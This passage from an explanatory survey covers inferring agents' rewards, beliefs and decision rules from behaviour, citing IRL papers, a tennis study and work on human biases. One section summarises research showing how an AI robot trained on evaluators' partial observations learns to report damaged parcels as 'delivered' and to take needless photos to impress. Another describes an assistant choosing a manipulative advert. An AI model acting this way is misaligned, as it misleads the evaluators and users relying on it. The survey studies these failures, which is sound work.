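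Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this in two steps. They first search for a machine, of limited size, whose nodes best narrow down which event comes next. They then run maximum-entropy IRL on location and node together. In a simulated office, their method learned to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four places in order. Two standard IRL methods learned none of these tasks, though they did learn the simpler one of reaching a single place. Those methods could not represent whether the agent had already fetched the coffee, so the result mainly shows that the learner needs some form of memory.

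*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) partly answers the separate question of whether behaviour determines the machine. The observer knows the dynamics, the labels that mark the relevant places, and how the agent's action probabilities depend on its location and the labels it has passed, but never sees rewards or nodes. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint, and a program searches for the smallest machine that satisfies them all.

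With $n$ states and at most $u$ nodes, histories of length $nu^2$ are enough for the observer. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most $nu^2$ combinations of a state and two nodes, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the loop between the repeats leaves the end point unchanged, so any disagreement between the candidate and the agent's behaviour appears in a history within this bound. For a patrol of four rooms with 16 squares and four nodes, the bound is 256 steps, but histories of length 6 were enough in practice.

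However, this guarantee covers only machines that predict the same behaviour, and one of their examples shows how different those can be. A robot must stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement on the way. If it succeeds, it earns a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. Either way, its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. With four nodes allowed, more than 1,000 machines fit this behaviour. Insisting on the smallest machine produces an answer with three nodes, but one of them must stand for both success and failure, since the robot behaves identically after either. That answer therefore loses the distinction the robot's owner would care about most.

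Knowing the labels is a strong assumption. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) drop it in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* and infer from behaviour which squares count as the same kind of place. The bound on the length of histories stays the same. On the patrol task, the method found 36 solutions, and all of them were the true machine and the true grouping of squares under different names.

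The computation is heavy, with 414 million constraints for that task at length 9. An active version looks for pairs of histories that about half of the remaining candidate machines send to the same node, then checks how the agent behaves after each history. Each check can rule out many candidates at once, like the mazes that Amin and Singh's algorithm chose. The active version needed about 292,000 constraints and half the total running time. Both versions assume we know the exact action probabilities after each history, and Shehab and colleagues leave open how well the method would work with a limited record of behaviour.

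### Logical specifications

A logical specification describes a task as a rule that a run either satisfies or breaks, such as "reach a yellow tile and avoid red ones". *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) assumes that the observer has a set of candidate rules and a prior over them. For each rule, the observer computes the probability that a soft-optimal agent rewarded for satisfying the rule would act as observed, then multiplies it by the rule's prior probability.

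This makes it possible to learn from failure. In their example, wind blows an agent off course and keeps it from completing its task, but you can still tell what it was trying to do from its attempts to correct its path. Rules also combine more safely than numerical rewards. A robot that maximises the sum of two rewards may accept some damage to go faster, while a run that satisfies "deliver the parcel and avoid the stairs" can't include the stairs.

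A rule may depend on the entire run, so a direct calculation would have to consider every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the run's length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid this with a binary decision diagram, a compressed decision tree that merges identical branches. They prove that the diagram's size grows only linearly with the run's length.

The choice of candidate rules still matters where behaviour is uninformative. Two candidates might be "be at the shop at closing time" and "be at the shop at closing time, in dry weather". The courier makes her last decision before she knows the final weather, which is dry 70 per cent of the time. If she values satisfying the second rule $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ times as much as satisfying the first, the two rules predict the same behaviour. An observer who doesn't assume a size for the reward can't tell them apart,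 and would probably choose the shorter one.

### Priors learned from other tasks

An observer can learn the prior from other agents or tasks instead of writing it down. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) represent the reward as a neural network. They look for starting parameter values from which a few updates, based on a few demonstrations of a task, produce a reward that predicts further demonstrations of that task. Stopping after a few updates keeps the parameters close to their starting values, which has much the same effect as a bell-curve prior centred on those values. The equivalence is exact only in simple cases, and Xu and colleagues call it a coarse approximation for deep networks.

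They tested the method in simulated houses where an agent had to find a place or object, or carry an object somewhere. The learner trained on 1,004 tasks and then saw five demonstrations of each new one. In familiar houses, the learned reward led to success on 77.3 per cent of new tasks, against 65.4 per cent for a learner that started from scratch. In unfamiliar houses, the figures were 82.6 and 76.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from the harder carrying tasks. A network trained to do well on average across the earlier tasks did worse on the new ones than a network that started from scratch, so the method of pooling experience also mattered.

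In a separate navigation test, the learner that started from scratch caught up after about 20 demonstrations, so the prior was replacing data that the observer could have collected. A learned prior is less useful for preferences that behaviour never reveals. If none of the earlier couriers could influence the weather, the observer learns no more about whether they like dry weather from a thousand of their records than from one. Records from couriers who chose between a wet town and a dry one would help, but only if this courier resembles them. Xu and colleagues similarly assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

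The feature-matching rule carries a further risk because it raises a feature's weight whenever the record contains more of that feature than the model expects. Suppose a learner includes dry weather as a feature, and the recorded month happened to be unusually dry. The modelled courier can't change the weather, so the gap never closes and every revision raises the weight by the same amount. If the learner stops after 20 revisions, it will report a liking for dry weather that reflects only luck and the number of revisions. A learner that scores only the probabilities of the courier's choices avoids this error, because the weight doesn't affect those probabilities.

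### Predictions that survive a wrong assumption

According to Rawat and Rust, Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) show that behaviour determines some predictions about changed conditions even when it doesn't determine the reward.

For example, the table compares the true reward of the courier without weather with the reward inferred from the zero anchor, which describes her badly.

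| Change | Leaves home: true reward | Leaves home: zero anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A bonus of 0.5 each time she chooses to move | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| All rewards triple | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The rewards at the shop double | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The two rewards differ by a potential shaping. Adding the same bonus to both leaves that difference unchanged, and because the dynamics are also unchanged, the shaping still has no effect on her policy. Tripling every reward triples the difference, which is still a potential shaping. Doubling only the shop's rewards produces a difference that is not a potential shaping. The zero anchor then predicts that she will leave home less often when the shop becomes more rewarding, but she will actually leave more often.

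The same distinction applies to judgements about her welfare. The zero anchor gives the courier a value of 12.34 at home and 3.44 at the shop, although she is better off at the shop. But both rewards give the same gain from the bonus, about 2.6 if she starts at home and 2.4 if she starts at the shop. The shaping shifts her value by the same amount before and after the change, so it cancels out of the gain.

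Predictions are more likely to fail when the dynamics change, as the closed road showed, although the investing firm's behaviour remained predictable in a far more volatile economy. To predict the effect of a known bonus, the observer does not need the anchor but must still express the bonus in units of the courier's noise. If the city plans to pay her a euro per trip, the observer has to know how much a euro matters to her, which usually requires a record of how she responded when her pay changed.

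## What if the agent believes in a different world model?

A courier plans with the dynamics she believes in, even if they are wrong. Suppose nine in ten of her moves succeed, but after an unlucky week she expects fewer than half to. An observer who tallies the outcomes learns the true rate rather than the one she plans with.

The problem is simplest when she plans only one step ahead. Let $\hat p$ be the success rate she believes in, and let $g$ be the reward for being at the shop minus the reward for being at home. Her log-odds of moving from home are then

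$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{move})}{\pi(\text{stay})} = \gamma\, \hat p\, g.$$

If the courier believes the true rate of 0.9 and values the shop at 1 more than home, her log-odds of leaving home are $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.81$. If she believes the rate is 0.45 and values the shop at 2 more than home, they are $0.9 \times 0.45 \times 2$, which is also 0.81. She leaves home 69 per cent of the time in both cases, so we couldn't determine from any record of her choices which case is true.

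Correcting the couriers' belief would make them behave differently from each other. If someone convinces both that 90 per cent of moves succeed, the first carries on as before, while the second now leaves home 83 per cent of the time.

A false belief can also reverse the inferred goal. Suppose the left turn at a junction leads to the shop and the right turn leads home, but the courier believes the opposite. She turns right because she wants to reach the shop. An observer who uses the true map concludes that she wants to go home.

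How much a false belief matters depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If the courier plans over her whole future, her behaviour stays the same when her belief falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the shop's value rises from 1 to only 1.11, rather than to 2. She can retry a failed move, and a place that is hard to get back to is worth more to someone already there, which nearly offsets the lower chance of success. An observer who wrongly assumed her beliefs were accurate would misjudge her reward by only about a tenth. But this also makes her belief hard to detect. With the shop worth 1, she leaves home 71 per cent of the time if she believes 0.9 and 69 per cent if she believes 0.45. Even an observer who knew her reward would need about 2,400 decisions to see that difference at two standard errors.

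In the version with weather, the courier's policy could not determine her reward even when the observer knew the dynamics. Her beliefs now add at most 24 more unknowns, or 5 if the observer knows that she believes in the correct dependency graph.

### Believed control over the weather

An agent's preference about an exogenous variable doesn't show in her behaviour because her actions don't affect that variable. This result depends on whether she believes her actions affect it, regardless of whether they do.

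Suppose a superstitious courier thinks that setting out raises the chance of dry weather from 0.7 to 0.8, and a dry step is worth 1 to her. If she plans one step ahead, this belief adds $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.09$ to her log-odds of moving. Her liking for dry weather now affects what she does, even though setting out has no effect on the weather. An observer who assumes that her beliefs are accurate has to explain the extra 0.09 in some other way, for instance by overestimating the shop's value to her by 0.11.

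The reverse can happen too. If the city's streets have a movable roof and the courier doesn't know she can operate it, the observer can't learn from her behaviour whether she likes dry weather. The observer therefore has to test for hidden preferences by following the arrows forward from the action in the graph the agent believes in.

### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set up the full problem with three unknowns: the reward, the dynamics the agent believes in, and the true dynamics. The learner looks for the combination that makes the record most probable, which means maximising

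$$\sum_t \Big[ \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\ \text{reward, believed dynamics}) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t;\ \text{true dynamics}) \Big].$$

The first term scores the agent's choices, and the second scores what happened afterwards. The learner starts with rough dynamics estimated from the observed transitions and plans under its current guesses. It then calculates how each $Q$ value would change if each parameter changed slightly. This calculation resembles planning, and each pass shrinks the error by at least the discount factor. The learner then moves all the parameters in the direction that improves the score, and repeats.

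If the believed and true dynamics are separate, the outcomes in the second term contain no information about beliefs. The learner must infer both beliefs and reward from the choices alone, so it still can't distinguish a believed probability of 0.9 and a reward of 1 from a believed probability of 0.45 and a reward of 2. In their experiments, Herman and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows the true dynamics. Outcomes and choices are then evidence about the same probabilities, and the learner can even infer something about transitions it has never observed. For example, if an agent always walks round a forest, the learner never sees how moves turn out there, but the detour suggests that they often fail.

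They tested this on a grid laid over a satellite image. In open terrain, a move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slipped to one side. In forest, it succeeded 30 per cent of the time. The simulated agent preferred roads and one goal square, and had to choose between shortcuts through the forest and longer, more reliable routes. The learner estimated two reward weights and nine sets of outcome probabilities, one for each direction on each terrain and one for staying put.

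Herman and colleagues report that the joint method needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that estimated the dynamics first and then the reward. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately and made better predictions when the learned reward and dynamics were carried over to a second satellite image. The experiment shows that an expert's choices can help a learner estimate how the world works. It doesn't test whether the method can detect a false belief, because the simulated expert had none.

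### Watching tasks with known rewards

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) allows the agent's beliefs to be wrong and uses a different kind of outside knowledge, the rewards for some tasks. The method infers the agent's beliefs from its behavior on those tasks, then uses those beliefs to infer what the agent wants on other tasks.

Suppose someone pays the courier a known amount to go to a depot, which she considers as hard to reach as the shop. The pay is worth 1 in units of the noise in her choices. If she plans one step ahead and her log-odds of setting out for the depot are 0.405, she must believe the success rate is $0.405/0.9 = 0.45$. Her log-odds for the shop are 0.81, so the shop is worth 2. The observer can find this without working out her belief, because twice the log-odds means twice the reward when she thinks both moves are equally likely to succeed.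 Even without knowing how noisy her choices are, the observer can still conclude that the shop is worth twice the depot's pay.

In larger problems, the learner fits one model of the believed dynamics for all the tasks and a separate $Q$ function for each. It minimises

$$-\sum_{i} \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2 .$$

The first sum rewards a good fit to the actions recorded on each task $i$. The second penalizes $\delta_i(s,a)$, the amount by which $Q_i$ violates the soft Bellman equation under the known reward and the believed dynamics, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty forces the learner to find beliefs under which the agent's actions would make sense.

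One known task is rarely enough to infer an agent's world model, because the agent's choices show only how much more likely it thinks one action is than another to earn that task's reward. Reddy and colleagues warn that a model fitted to a single task may always predict the best possible next state. They therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that the agent's only mistake is to confuse the effects of one action with those of another. Under this assumption, a user may expect the left button to do what the right button really does, but never expects an outcome that no button could produce.

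In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the reward of a user with false beliefs, while IRL that used beliefs inferred from tasks with known rewards succeeded. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which inferred the reward and the beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method. Much of the gap is probably because the two-step method was given some of the rewards. Reddy and colleagues say their own method could in principle run without known rewards, but it then usually fails to find the right beliefs.

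They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites counted as a separate task. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The dynamics that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real game.

The researchers then built an assistant around these inferred beliefs. When a player pressed a button, the program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and took the action that would actually bring it closest to that point. This did not require knowing which landing site the player wanted. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also switched between thrusters more quickly, at 84 actions per minute instead of 18. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended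 actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

These results show that the inferred dynamics are useful, but we can't check them directly against what the players believed. A player who knows the physics perfectly but reacts late will also act as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The assistant could help in all of these cases, but teaching players the physics would help only if their beliefs were wrong.

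The method also assumes that the user's beliefs don't change during the observation, so it suits practised users better than beginners. In the tests with continuous states, the believed dynamics had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues say that inferring larger models would require stronger assumptions.

Other researchers have used known goals to infer beliefs in more specialised settings. Reddy and colleagues cite work by Golub and colleagues on brain-machine interface control and by Rafferty and colleagues on educational games. In Rafferty's work, a program infers a student's misconceptions from their moves and uses them to choose hints. The program selects from a fixed list of possible misconceptions, while Reddy's method can estimate continuous quantities such as game speed.

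### Professional tennis

In sport, the reward is known from the rules. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied whether top players choose the direction of their serves well. A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The researchers assume he is trying to win the service game. They have to infer how likely he thinks each kind of serve is to land in, and how likely he thinks he is to win the rally if it does.

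These probabilities may depend on the score and on the directions of recent serves, which gives 324 situations. An unrestricted model would need 4,536 parameters for each pair of players, far more than the data could support. The preferred version has 44, of which 32 describe the outcomes of serves and 12 describe the server's choices.

Game theory predicts that a server who deliberately varies his directions will do equally well with each, because otherwise he would gain by using the best one more. The data contradict this for nine of the ten pairs of players studied. If Nadal had always picked the best direction against Djokovic, and Djokovic had not adapted, Nadal would have won an estimated 92 per cent of his service games instead of 71. A small advantage on each point adds up over a game, so a server who wins 55 per cent of points wins about 62 per cent of games.

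To find out why the players fall short, Anderson and colleagues estimated the outcome probabilities in two ways. The first estimate used only the outcomes of the serves. The second also used the server's choices, assuming he chose well. They interpret this second estimate as the server's beliefs, and conclude that the players lose games mainly because their beliefs are wrong, not because they fail to act sensibly on them.

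The inferred beliefs depend heavily on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. The table gives the share of service games won, the share the inferred beliefs imply under two planning horizons, and the share the best choice of directions would win.

| Server and receiver | Games won | Implied if he plans for the point | Implied if he plans for the game | Best directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
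| Nadal to Djokovic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Murray to Djokovic | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Nadal to Federer | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

If Murray plans for the whole game, his serves imply he expects to win 58 per cent of his service games against Djokovic, far fewer than he actually wins. If he thinks only about the current point, his beliefs imply a realistic 72 per cent. Anderson and colleagues consider the shorter horizon more plausible in most cases because it fits the data better. So an observer who knows the agent's reward can infer its beliefs only if they also have the right decision rule.

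Caution is also needed because the second estimate has to fit the actual outcomes as well as the choices, so it is a compromise between what the server seems to believe and what is true. Another reason is that a player may vary his serves to stop the receiver from learning a pattern. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that a receiver would eventually adapt to a server who always picked the best direction, and they don't recommend that professionals serve that way. If servers are guarding against this adaptation, the objective assumed for them is too narrow, and some of their caution will appear in the estimate as false belief.

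### From known goals to a world model

Planning derives a policy from dynamics and a goal, while IRL infers a goal from a policy and dynamics. *General Agents Need World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the dynamics from a policy and known goals.

Their method gives the agent a choice between two tasks. For the courier, one task is to attempt ten moves from home and have at most $k$ succeed, and the other is to have more than $k$ succeed. The two tasks begin with different actions, so the agent's first action shows which one it has picked. An agent that wants to complete its task will pick the one it is more likely to complete.

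If the success rate is 0.9, the chance that more than eight of ten moves succeed is 74 per cent, and the chance that more than nine succeed is 35 per cent. The agent therefore picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is 8 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 9. The observer takes the switching point, 9 out of 10, as an estimate of the success rate. An agent that plans perfectly but believes the rate is 0.45 would switch at 4. With $n$ moves the error is less than $1/n$, so with 100 moves the observer can estimate the rate to within one percentage point.

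Richens and colleagues prove a general version. They assume a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed dynamics that let it reach any state from any other. The agent must accept any goal, including goals with many stages, and its chance of success must be close to the best possible. Under these conditions, an observer can estimate the transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. The estimates become more accurate as the agent becomes more competent and can handle longer goals.

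An observer can extract an agent's probability estimates only if the agent handles long goals. A perfect optimiser that only has to reach the shop at the next step will choose to move whether it thinks the chance of success is 0.9 or 0.45, so its choice doesn't show which estimate it holds. An agent that handles only one-step goals may therefore have no accurate estimates to extract.

The guarantee concerns the true dynamics because it assumes the agent succeeds in the real world. An agent that plans well under false beliefs would reveal those beliefs instead, as the courier who switches at 4 does. The method is of little use for studying people who pursue their own goals, as the courier does, because an observer can't give them new goals at will. It suits AI systems built to follow instructions, because an experimenter can set their goals.

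### A user with an outdated map

A person instructing a machine may leave out a goal because they expect it to be met anyway, but the machine's world model may differ from theirs. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to a museum. She would also like to see the city centre, but she doesn't mention it because she doesn't know about the metro and thinks every route goes through the centre. If the guide takes her by metro, she reaches the museum but misses the centre.

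Her mistaken map is a clue to what she left out. A bottleneck is a state that lies on every path from the start to the goal. The method assumes that any unspoken subgoal is a bottleneck in the user's model. The machine doesn't know this model exactly, but has a set of candidates for it, and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the bottlenecks in each candidate model. To test a state, the machine imposes a penalty for visiting it that is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan is still worthwhile, there is a way round the state, so it is not a bottleneck.
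2. Work out which combinations of these states it can really visit on the way to the goal. If it can visit all of them, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, ask the user whether she cares about each state that it can't reach at all.
4. Choose further questions so that the expected number is as small as possible. Stop once a plan covers every wish that remains possible, or once it is clear that no plan can.

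The first step needs only the possible transitions in each model, not their probabilities, because a path that works one time in a hundred is still an alternative route. Even an infinite set of candidate models has only finitely many patterns of possible transitions to check. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about the unreachable states first is optimal.

In simulated mazes with 64 squares, the method needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when asking about every bottleneck. In a four-room layout of the same size, both approaches needed 3.2, so the reduction depends on the map. The search for achievable combinations took about five minutes on a large server, which is long for such a small world.

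In a study, 54 people each watched two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single well-chosen question. When asked which they would buy, 68.5 per cent chose the second. The preference was clearer for a tour guide, where the thorough robot asked 22 questions, than for an office assistant, where it asked five. The study shows that people dislike long questionnaires, which gives the approach some support. There is less support for the assumption that users always answer correctly, since only about 68 per cent of participants' answers matched what the best plan required.

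The method also misses unstated wishes for things the user didn't think were inevitable. If the tourist wanted to see the city centre but forgot to say so, and she knew of a route that avoided it, the centre would not be a bottleneck in her model and the machine would never ask her about it.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer and fitting a reward to the answers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where evaluators see only part of the behaviour, such as a log or a camera image, so their answers depend on what they think happened.

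Suppose a customer evaluates a delivery robot. An intact parcel is worth 2 to her, a damaged one −3, and no delivery 0. The report she sees is either a photo of the intact parcel, the bare word "delivered", or "not delivered". When she sees the bare word, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of damage, so that report is worth $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5$ to her. If she is soft-optimal, she prefers it to "not delivered" 82 per cent of the time.

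A learner that assumes she saw everything will make two kinds of mistake. When the robot damages a parcel and reports "delivered", the learner gives the damage a value of 1.5. The robot then learns to hand over broken parcels instead of admitting failure. Lang and colleagues call behaviour that makes things look better than they are "deceptive inflation".

The second mistake concerns good deliveries. Suppose taking a photo delays the parcel, which lowers the delivery's real value to the customer from 2 to 1.8. The photo also raises the apparent value from 1.5 to 1.8, so the robot learns to take photos anyway. Lang and colleagues call such wasted effort to impress the evaluator "overjustification". They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any behaviour learned in this way that is worse than the best possible must show at least one of the two faults.

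A learner that models the customer's beliefs can avoid both. Her choices show that she values a photo 0.5 more than the bare word. The photo rules out a 10 per cent chance of damage, so she must value an intact parcel $0.5/0.1 = 5$ more than a damaged one. Her choices between a photo and "not delivered" show that she values an intact parcel 2 more than no parcel. Together, these comparisons determine all three values up to a constant.

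Without photos, the values are no longer identifiable. The customer's only comparison, between "delivered" and "not delivered", is consistent with values of 2 for an intact parcel and −3 for a damaged one, but also with 1.5 for both. In general, feedback stays the same when the values change by the same average amount under every belief the evaluator comes to hold. Likewise, the courier's gamble at the shop stayed hidden because it averaged zero under the weather she expected. Lang and colleagues show that the structure of the world can remove some of this ambiguity, since the value of a whole run must equal the sum of the rewards of the states it passes through.

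This inference requires the right model of the evaluator's beliefs. If the learner thinks the customer expects damage half the time after a bare "delivered", it calculates a difference of only $0.5/0.5 = 1$ between intact and damaged parcels. It then values a damaged parcel at 1, which is better than no delivery. Any assumed risk above 25 per cent leads to the same wrong ranking.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) ask how far this requirement can be relaxed. They describe each run by features, such as damage and delay, and an evaluator's belief by how much of each feature she expects. The learner can use a richer set of features than hers, as long as some weighting of that set reproduces both her judgements and her true values. They call this a covering of her belief model. If the feedback also leaves no ambiguity within the richer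 model, the learner recovers her true values.

They tentatively suggest that the internal representations of a large neural network could supply the richer set once developers have adapted the network to interpret evidence as an evaluator would. Developers need to do this because the network may detect things that people miss. For example, it might detect a broken parcel from a detail in the log that means nothing to the customer. If the learner assumes that she noticed the damage too, it will treat her approval as approval of the damage.

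## What if it is unknown how the agent turns goals into actions?

So far, the observer has mostly been able to assume the agent's decision rule, usually soft optimality. But people procrastinate, give in to temptation and misjudge how long things take, so the observer may have to infer the decision rule along with the reward.

Suppose a courier always moves when she is at home and always stays when she is at the shop. At least five pairs of a decision rule and a reward fit this behaviour perfectly, and an assistant trying to maximise her reward should act very differently depending on which pair is correct.

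| Decision rule | Reward | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for the highest total reward | 1 for each step at the shop | Keep her at the shop |
| Plans for the lowest total reward | −1 for each step at the shop | Keep her away from the shop |
| Follows a habit, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving from home or staying at the shop | Let her go on choosing as she does |
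| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the same choices | Make her choose differently |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that for any policy and any reward, some decision rule produces that policy from that reward. Their proof uses a rule that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

A second environment doesn't help here, although it can expose potential shaping. A perfect minimiser of a reward's negative makes the same choices as a perfect maximiser of the reward in every possible world. A habit can also specify what she would do in each world. The first three pairs can therefore predict her equally well everywhere. This becomes a problem when an AI system takes the reward from one of them and maximises it with its own decision rule.

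The assistant also has no safe option. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which it incurs at least half the maximum possible loss. For example, if the courier spends her whole life at the shop, that is worth 10 under the first reward in the table and −10 under the second. An assistant that makes her spend half her time there loses 5 under either reward.

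### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists routinely choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. The argument has four steps:

1. Applying a decision rule to a reward produces a policy. A program for any pair that fits the courier therefore becomes a program for her policy with a short addition.
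2. A program for her policy becomes a program for the habit pair with another short addition: "ignore the reward and do this; the reward is zero".
3. The habit pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than any other pair that fits, including the true one. If the additions have lengths $c_1$ and $c_2$, then
$$K(\text{habit pair}) \le K(\text{policy}) + c_2 \le K(\text{true pair}) + c_1 + c_2.$$
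4. Two minus signs turn the true pair into its negative, so those two are about equally complex as well.

If a courier can find the shop from anywhere in a large city, a habit rule can describe this behavior with the short program "do whatever someone planning a route to the shop would do" and still set the reward to zero. The rule doesn't need a very long list of habits because it uses the same shortcut as "plan a route to the shop."

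The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest possible name, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the additions are short. Their exact length matters because, in the usual prior based on this measure, each extra bit halves a pair's probability. With additions of only ten bits, the true pair could still be about 1,000 times as probable as the habit pair, so the four steps alone don't show that a simplicity prior favours the wrong answer.

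That requires the true pair to be much more complex than the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. They argue that the true pair must specify how far each choice is a mistake. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to specify the size of every such effect. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. If all this takes 100 bits more than the policy does, the prior favours the habit pair by an enormous factor, and no record of behaviour can change those odds. The conjecture is plausible for people, but much less so for a simulated courier whose program contains a short planner and a short reward.

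Other measures of simplicity don't help identify the true pair. Counting running time as well as length barely penalizes the habit pair, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the rule and the reward to be equally complex excludes the extreme pairs, but an observer could still use the habit pair in some states and the immediate-reward pair in the others.

The essay *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* argues that this sceptical argument, unlike most radical ones, matters in practice, because AI developers can't ignore errors about human preferences and because the usual way out, a preference for simplicity, fails.

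### Why better predictions don't help

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem, which he considers wide open, is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

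Christiano argues that an AI system can match a human expert by copying the expert, but to do better, it has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes. A model that predicts the expert perfectly reproduces those mistakes too. He therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". Engineers can't train that model simply by rewarding accurate predictions, because a model can predict what a person does without separating what the person wants from what they get wrong.

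He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that the question always has an answer. If the human brain optimises anything, the most likely candidate is reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values.

The line between mistakes and preferences also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an assistant can show the courier an advert after which she always buys a certain coffee. She may still plan rationally and have acquired a taste for the coffee, or her reward may be unchanged and the advert may have overridden her planning. Her total reward is 8 without the advert. With it, her total is 10 on the first account and 7.9 on the second. Even if the assistant gives the first account a probability of only 10 per cent, showing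 the advert has an expected value of $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 7.9 = 8.11$. This is more than the 8 she gets without it, so the assistant shows the advert. Armstrong and Mindermann give a general version of this argument.

### Writing the biases in by hand

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards and decision rules are reasonable, and that these assumptions can't be inferred from behaviour. One approach is to write down the biases that psychologists have found in people and let the learner work out which ones the agent has.

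*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. Unlike ordinary discounting, hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. Suppose $k = 1$ and a walker values a doughnut at 4 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is six, the doughnut is worth $4/4 = 1$ and the meal $10/7 \approx 1.4$, so she sets out for the café. If her route passes the doughnut shop, then when she reaches it the doughnut is worth 4 and the meal, still three steps away, is worth only $10/4 = 2.5$, so she goes in for the doughnut.

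A "naive" agent doesn't foresee that it will give in to the temptation of doughnuts along its route, while a "sophisticated" agent does and may take a longer route to avoid them. An observer who treats every deviation as random noise would conclude that the naive agent simply prefers doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues' learner infers the agent's preferences, beliefs, type, discounting and noise together. In one test, an agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking a detour on the way to the café. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. That is hardly distinguishable from an even split, given the margin of error of 7 points, but it suggests that people don't just count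 choices.

In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café rated explanations of a single walk. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Comparing the learner's inferences with people's judgments is the natural test, but agreement only shows that the learner shares people's assumptions. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards. Armstrong and Mindermann would add that people can agree about one another's mistakes only because they share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

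Other researchers fix different parts of the decision rule. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model agents who plan, act and then plan again, so a learner can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) let the analyst choose which parts to fix and which to learn. For instance, the analyst could fix a doctor's goal and infer how flexible the doctor's decisions are. They argue that some normative assumptions are necessary, but not perfect optimality.

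### Learning the biases from data

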